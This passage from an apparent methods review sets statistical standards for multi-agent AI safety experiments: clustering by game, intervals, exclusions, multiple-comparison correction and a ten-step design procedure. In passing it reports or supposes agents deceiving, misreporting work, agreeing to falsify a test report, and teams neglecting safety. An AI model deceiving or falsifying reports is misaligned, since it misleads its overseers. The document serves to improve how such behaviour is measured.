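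A confidence interval for the 10th percentile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each game has a 10% chance of falling below the true 10th percentile, so the number of games below it follows a binomial distribution. With 30 games, a 95% confidence interval runs from the worst game to the eighth-worst. There is a 4% chance that no game falls below the true value, which would make even the worst observed game too favorable an estimate. For the smallest published cell, with 21 games, that chance is 11%.

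Srinivasan and colleagues use a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness but still resamples the observed games, so it cannot produce a value below the worst of them. They call it reassuring that the measures that raise the average also hold up in the worst games. This pattern is plausible, especially where the average score is very high, but individual comparisons of 10th percentiles are too uncertain to support a ranking of the measures or guarantee a minimum level of safety.

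Shen and colleagues rely on extremes when they report that teams produce the solutions that deviate most from the models' ethical guidelines. The most extreme of 15 games is weak evidence of how often such solutions occur, and would probably be more extreme if they ran more games.

### Five models and a few tasks

*Aligning AI Teams* publishes its effects separately for each model, which makes it possible to treat the five models as a small sample. These are the differences in safety score, in percentage points:

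| Model | Single agent minus team, sepsis | Single agent minus team, news | Gain from document and lead, sepsis | Gain from document and lead, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 | 84.2 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 | 19.1 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Average | 27.1 | 12.0 | 35.9 | 9.0 |
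| 95% interval over models | −3 to 57 | 5 to 19 | 0 to 71 | 3 to 15 |

The large average gap on the sepsis task is not significant in this analysis (p = 0.07), but the smaller gap on the news task is (p = 0.007). The news gap is more consistent from model to model, so it is stronger evidence that another model of the same kind would also show a gap. The average sepsis gap is still clear for the five models tested, because each played dozens of games.

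Srinivasan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the average sepsis gap, from a regression on 1,054 games with standard errors clustered by combination of model and arrangement. The total of 30 clusters looks adequate, but only ten of them, five for each side, contribute directly to the comparison between single agents and unmodified teams, so the problem of few clusters applies here too.

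The same regression supports the paper's explanation that the gap arises because agents in teams leave safety to someone else. Another language model labelled the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Adding these three behaviors to the regression reduces the sepsis gap by 84% but the news gap by only 16%.

Srinivasan and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the five tests of this kind on each task. On the news task, two of the uncorrected intervals exclude zero, but both corrected p-values are 0.055, and they report these results as nonsignificant. They also point out that they observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so the 84% is not a causal estimate.

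Another problem is that the model that labeled the sepsis transcripts was given each game's final score first. Its instructions required a quotation for every label and prohibited reasoning backwards from the score, but the score could still have biased the labels. Relabeling the same transcripts without the scores would be a simple way to check.

The two studies of the software tasks also allow a rare comparison of independent estimates. For Opus 4.1 on the news task, Shen and colleagues found a gap of 14.2 points and Srinivasan and colleagues found one of 14.6, although they used different software and team structures. On the sepsis task, the gaps were 15.4 and 4.7 points respectively. Chance could easily explain this apparent failure to replicate, because the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 8 points.

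The small number of scenarios limits the conclusions of *Worse Together* in only one of its four environments. Three have 24 or 25 scenarios each, but the one in which agents compete to get software changes approved before a deadline has three. There, teams achieved 81% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 78% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator, which did better in every scenario. With three scenarios, however, a two-sided permutation test that swaps the labels within scenarios cannot give a p-value below 0.25. The result holds for these scenarios but is weak evidence about others. The most successful remedy in this environment, a team lead with a fixed list of priorities, was also tested in only five games per scenario for each model.

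Paliskara and colleagues also found that a smaller share of agents take part as teams grow. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But the scenarios differed by team size, with ten for the smallest teams, eight for the middle size and seven for the largest, so the unit for this comparison is the scenario rather than the game. Their regression on team size accounts for this by resampling scenarios. The decline is very large, but seven scenarios is a small sample for estimating how much of it is due to team size alone.

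### Games that drop out

The intervals above do not account for games that the researchers excluded. In the computing-budget environment of *Worse Together*, the researchers dropped any game in which an agent's calls to the model failed repeatedly. This removed 101 of the 500 team games with Opus 5 but none of the coordinator's games. Teams make more calls, so there are more chances for a call to fail, and the researchers may have excluded the most active teams most often.

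The main result holds even in the worst case. The team games that remained after exclusions averaged 30% of the best possible result. If every excluded team game had been perfect, that average would have risen to about 44%, still below the coordinator's 64%. Some of the comparisons between remedies are less certain. For one version of the team lead with Sonnet 5, only 26 of 160 games with eight users remained, and the results of the other 134 cannot be calculated.

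A technical fault may also explain one of the study's small but significant differences. In the clinic environment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did 3.2 points worse (interval 1.3 to 5.1) when its agents could not message each other. In those games, the software permanently shut down agents that gave five empty replies in a row. As a result, at least 6% of urgent patients in half of the scenarios called an agent that no longer answered, and none of them got an appointment in time. Depending on how many of these patients would otherwise have got one in time, the fault could account for one to three of the 3.2 points.

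In the consulting tasks, dropping out can be the safe behavior, as when an agent refuses to write a proposal for an illegal scheme. Shen and colleagues gave refusals the highest ethics score, then repeated the analysis without them. The gap between single agents and teams fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded games without a proposal, which removed as many as 124 of the 150 games in a cell. Their comparison for that cell describes only the minority of games in which the agent complied.

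They handled another gap in the data better. For Opus 4.7 with prompts that put business first, 81 of 150 single-agent games lacked scores, mostly because calls to the judge model had failed. They repeated the comparison on the four scenarios with complete data, and again with a second judge that had scored nearly all the games. For one team structure, the team deficit was 0.81 points in the main analysis and 0.68 and 0.74 in the two checks. For the other, it was 0.95, 0.51 and 1.22, so we can be confident that there was a deficit but not about how large it was.

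Paliskara and colleagues also selected games on purpose. To test remedies in the personal assistant environment, they replayed games in which the team had failed to honor the user's request. Failed games often succeed on a second attempt by luck, so they also replayed them with no remedy as a control, and 45.5% of the failed Opus 5 games succeeded. Letting only a team lead place the order gave a success rate of 47.4%, which is practically no improvement but would have looked impressive without the control. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages gave 73.1%, about 28 points above the control, a difference of more than four standard errors.

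### Compared with laboratory economics

Multi-agent researchers can get independent observations more easily than economists can, and their studies commonly have 30 to 200 games per condition. But when runs are few, it is still tempting to treat each agent as a separate observation. The cloned-agent study, which reports analyses both by agent and by run, is an example.

The two fields are about equally weak on statistical power. Shen, Srinivasan, and Kao and colleagues report no power calculation, although Srinivasan's cells are large enough to detect the biggest effects. Yang and Shi are the exception, but their power simulation underestimated how much results would vary between combinations of model and domain. Unlike most of these studies, the governance simulation and GVGAI-LLM corrected strictly for many tests but ran only five games per cell.

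Economists have moved further than multi-agent safety researchers toward correcting for multiple tests and preregistering their plans. Srinivasan and colleagues corrected one small family of tests out of several, and Gao and colleagues explained why they did not correct. Shen, Srinivasan, Kao and their colleagues mention no preregistered plan, so readers can't tell which of the many comparisons they had chosen to emphasize before they saw the results.

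## Analysis standards for multi-agent safety experiments

Researchers cannot fix most of the weaknesses in published studies after the games have finished. If a study used only three scenarios, no statistical test can increase that sample, and researchers have to choose the primary outcome before they see the results. The procedure below therefore starts with the claim and does not reach the statistical test until the seventh step.

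### A procedure in ten steps

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the models, scenarios and arms it covers. In a post on measurement science, NIST observes that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The claim comes first because it determines the unit, the tests and the number of scenarios.
2. Name the unit of replication. This is the game for a claim about one scenario, the scenario for a claim about a class of scenarios, and the model for a claim about models in general. Researchers then know their real sample size while they can still change it.
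3. Declare the primary outcome and list the tests in each family. The same dated plan should fix the statistical test, the judge's prompt and the rules for excluding games, since each of these is a way to adjust a result after seeing it.
4. Play some pilot games, perhaps twenty, and simulate power from how much they vary. Pilot games also expose broken tools and outcomes that never change. The effect to look for should be the smallest one that would matter in practice, because a promising pilot probably exaggerates the effect. Pilot games stay out of the main analysis.
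5. Spend the budget on games and scenarios before agents. Extra agents in the same game add less information than the same number of agents in new games.
6. If the claim is about interaction, include an arm in which agents get the same prompts and the same number of model calls but no messages from each other. In the experiment with cloned agents, those that reasoned alone showed about three quarters of the change that conversation had seemed to cause.
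7. Run all arms in random order over the same dates, and analyze one number per game (or per scenario) or use a method made for few clusters. Otherwise, a model update can look like an effect of the team, and eight agents can pass for eight observations.
8. Correct for multiple comparisons within each family. Correcting across unrelated claims only loses power.
9. Report effects in their original units, with intervals, the ICC and the number of games in every cell, including games that dropped out. Other researchers need the ICC to plan their own studies.
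10. Release a table with one row per game, and the transcripts if possible. Outsiders can work out that pairing by seed hardly helped in the Werewolf study only because Gao and colleagues published the counts.

### Exploratory and confirmatory results

A first look at a new hazard doesn't have to meet all ten requirements. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, distinguish exploratory probes, claims about mechanisms and claims meant to guide policy, and ask for stronger evidence at each level. For the statistics, two tiers are enough:

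| | Exploratory finding | Confirmatory claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Game or larger | Game or larger |
| Plan | Optional, but researchers report every comparison they made | Dated before the main games |
| Number of games | Any, with intervals | Enough for 80% power to detect an effect that would matter |
| Correction | Unnecessary if all results get equal prominence | Within each family |
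| Data | May be the games that suggested the finding | New games |
| Scenarios | One is enough | A sample, if the claim goes beyond those tested |

The confirmatory and exploratory tiers use the same unit of analysis because eight agents in one game aren't independent in either tier. A confirmatory claim that an arrangement is safe also needs an equivalence margin set in the analysis plan.

A single documented failure can be conclusive without a power analysis. If a transcript shows eight agents agreeing to falsify a test report, such agents can do that, and a claim that a safeguard always prevents it is false. Researchers only have to confirm that the failure is real by reading the transcript and checking that neither the prompt nor a software fault caused it.

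However, the transcript doesn't show the failure rate. One failure in ten games has a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%, and one in 1,000 games has an interval of 0.02% to 0.6%. If researchers publish the failure without the number of games, readers can't calculate an interval.

### The running example redesigned

The hypothetical study used 100 games of one scenario, ten for each combination of five models and two arms, and ran 30 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, each test on the share of agents that deceive would reach 80% power only if the true difference were at least 48 percentage points.

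The redesigned study also uses 100 games. The twenty games analyzed earlier are its pilot. The researchers treat the 25-point difference in those games as a hypothesis to test, and the only estimate they use from the pilot is the standard deviation, 27 points. They want to know whether having a manager changes how often agents deceive, averaged over the five models, in tasks where misreporting saves work.

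This question concerns a class of tasks, so the scenario is the unit of replication. The researchers write eight new scenarios and keep all of them, including any in which nobody deceives. Each of the five models plays each scenario once with a manager and once without, which uses the remaining 80 games. For each scenario, the researchers calculate the difference between the two arms for each model and average it across the models. The only primary test is a t-test on the eight averages. Results for individual models and for the other five outcomes are exploratory.

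The design has no arm without interaction, because its question is about managers rather than conversation.

The pilot covered only one scenario, so it cannot show how much a manager's effect varies between scenarios. The researchers therefore calculate the minimum detectable effect for several possibilities. The last column shows a design that spreads the same 80 games over 40 scenarios:

| Standard deviation of the effect between scenarios | Eight scenarios, each played by all five models | Forty scenarios, each played by one model |
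|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 17 points |
| 15 points | 26 points | 19 points |
| 25 points | 35 points | 21 points |

Forty scenarios would clearly be better if the researchers could write that many, but variants of one template would not be an adequate substitute because they would probably share the template's level of risk.

The redesign estimates the effects for individual models less precisely. Each model plays only eight pairs of games, so the standard error of its effect is at least 13.5 points. A developer who has to choose among the five models should make the five model comparisons the primary family and run more games.

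### Reporting the result

Suppose the eight scenario differences are 40, 7.5, 45, −10, 20, 27.5, −2.5 and 32.5 points. Their average is 20 and their standard deviation is also 20, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points. The results paragraph could then read:

> Across five models and eight scenarios, an average of 45% of agents with a manager deceived, compared with 25% of agents without one, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 37; t-test on eight scenario differences, p = 0.025). A planned permutation test that swaps the arms within scenarios gave p = 0.047. The difference ranged from −10 to 45 points across scenarios. It ranged from 8 to 31 points across models, which is no more variation than chance would produce. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between agents in the same game was 0.30 with a manager and 0.12 without. The result applies to these five models and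 to tasks in which misreporting saves work. The appendix reports all the exploratory comparisons on the other five outcomes.

The interval is wide, but it correctly reflects the number of scenarios. Counting all 640 agents as independent would have given an interval of 13 to 27 points. The estimate of 20 points may also be too high, as statistically significant results from small studies tend to be.

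A short table can hold the facts about the design that readers need to check such a paragraph:

| Item | Entry for the redesigned example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Effect of a manager on deception, averaged over five named models, in tasks where misreporting saves work |
| Unit of replication | Scenario (eight) |
| Games per cell | One for each model, scenario and arm, with eight agents per game |
| Lost games | Three restarted after failed model calls, two of them with a manager |
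| Primary family | One test |
| Exploratory comparisons | Five models on the primary outcome, and every test on the other five outcomes |
| Planned power | 80% for 26 points, if the effect varies between scenarios by 15 points |
| Judge | Agreement with human labels, separately for each arm |
| Versions | Model identifiers, dates, prompts and sampling settings |
| Data | One row per game, all transcripts and the dated plan |

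### What existing guidance leaves out

Most official guidance concerns benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 for organizations that evaluate language models and agents. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing beyond a benchmark's intended scope. It identifies randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items as two sources of variation.

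Those two sources are enough for a benchmark in which no answer affects another. In a multi-agent game, the shared conversation and the choice of opponents add variation that neither source covers. A mixed model like those NIST proposes in AI 800-3 could account for the conversation with a random effect for each game.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, asks NIST to go further. It calls for evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and release transcripts. The main reason is that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, and an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

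This distinction matters for teams of agents too, but the five runs per task that the Princeton researchers use can reveal only large inconsistencies. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in all five runs. The comment also treats agents one at a time, so it doesn't address whether an unpredictable failure came from the agent or from something another agent wrote.

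*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' AI evaluation bodies, builds on the NIST draft. It does not cover agentic evaluations, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results, all of which are part of a multi-agent safety experiment. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it points to other documents for the rest.

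*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) offers a more concrete standard for software engineering. It treats one complete run of a benchmark as one observation, the equivalent of treating one game as one observation. Researchers start with a minimum number of runs and continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In a demonstration on 164 programming problems, the target was an interval at most one percentage point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only the minimum of 30 runs, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder 7B needed 67 because its scores varied more.

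Stopping at a fixed interval width is much safer than stopping at a significant p-value because it does not favor results in either direction. But the experiment can still stop too soon if the first few games happen to be alike. Ortin advises researchers to report the stopping rule and assess it together with the interval's coverage.

The target width also has to suit the outcome. If no game shows any harm, the Wilson interval is narrower than ten percentage points after 35 games, so sampling stops while a harm rate of nearly 10% is still possible. Reaching the same target for the share of agents that deceive in the running example would take more than 110 games per cell.

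Ortin's list of what to report about models, prompts and dates applies unchanged to games, but the standard has no rules for agents that influence each other or for correcting for multiple tests. Its default interval for a difference between two systems is a bootstrap interval, which was much too narrow in the earlier example with five games per arm. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) covers a different part of the problem by carrying uncertainty across repeated attempts, tasks and scenarios. Multi-agent researchers could adapt this framework by treating each game as one attempt.

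Ye and colleagues' work is the most relevant to multi-agent research because they study simulated societies. In one of their experiments, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They gave the agents the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, in different formats. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a descriptive bullet list than when it was plain prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

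This problem does not show up in a confidence interval over games, because every game in a cell normally uses the same format. Ye and colleagues therefore propose a robustness audit. Researchers state the claim, list the design choices that might affect it, register which ones they will vary and what result would preserve the claim, report how sensitive the outcome is, and then limit the claim accordingly. The redesigned example could include a small audit without extra games by giving each scenario a different format, the same in both arms. The standard error would then include variation due to format.

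The audit gives little guidance on how many games are needed to call a result robust. Ye and colleagues ran 30 games per condition and correctly used the game as the unit of analysis, but 30 games give 80% power only for differences of about 0.74 standard deviations or more. In a second experiment, with 100 agents on a simulated social network, they found no significant effect of how much agents remember or how often they are active, and described such effects as small or null. To call an outcome robust to these choices, they would need an equivalence margin, which the registered criterion for preserving a claim could supply.

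The main text reports no correction for its many comparisons either. Tests of doubling the number of posts each agent sees gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.014 on two measures of polarization. The experiment varied five design choices and measured both outcomes for each, so it involved at least ten tests. Only the smaller p-value remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The effect of persona format on cooperation is too large for the correction to matter.

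Guidelines for trials with human participants are a good model for the format of a multi-agent standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 33 guidelines for studies of uplift, or how much AI helps people. Each comes with instructions, evidence and a rationale, so researchers can depart from a guideline when its rationale doesn't apply. NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also covers uplift and is open for comment until February 22.

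### Cost, new models and caution

Analyzing games instead of agents, correcting within families and publishing the data require no extra games, which matters because games with many agents are expensive. The redesigned example also uses no more games than the original. For single agents, *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on curating knowledge about fruit flies, attributes the lack of confidence intervals in several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, to the cost of running them. But an interval over tasks needs no new runs, and *FlyAOC* calculated its own from saved results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the statistical tools already exist and that researchers use them unevenly.

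Repeating runs costs money, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* acknowledges. But in its 60,000 runs of coding agents, a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked, so a study that runs everything only once cannot detect small improvements. To limit the cost, Ye and colleagues ask for less evidence when the claim is weaker and let researchers test only the design choices most likely to matter. A group that can afford only three games of a thousand-agent simulation can publish them as a case study, with transcripts, and make no claim about rates.

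Another objection is that developers replace models so quickly that a careful study describes a model nobody uses any more. This is a good reason to keep the scenarios, judge prompts and analysis code in a form that researchers can rerun on the next version. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials with human participants. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describes standardized task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure as emerging solutions to the difficulties of such trials. Multi-agent researchers can also rerun the whole experiment on each new version, because rerunning 80 games requires no new participants. Each new version adds a test to the family, so researchers should repeat any flagged comparison with new games.

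The exploratory tier exists so that strict standards don't delay warnings until harm has occurred. Researchers can publish a suspicious transcript or an uncorrected difference at once, provided they state how many games and comparisons it came from. The stricter requirements matter most for claims that a system is safe or that a safeguard works.

Developers also don't have to wait for a statistically significant result before making a decision. In the running example, a developer who saw 25 points more deception in the pilot could reasonably postpone giving its agents a manager, even with a p-value of 0.056, if waiting for another 80 games would do little harm.
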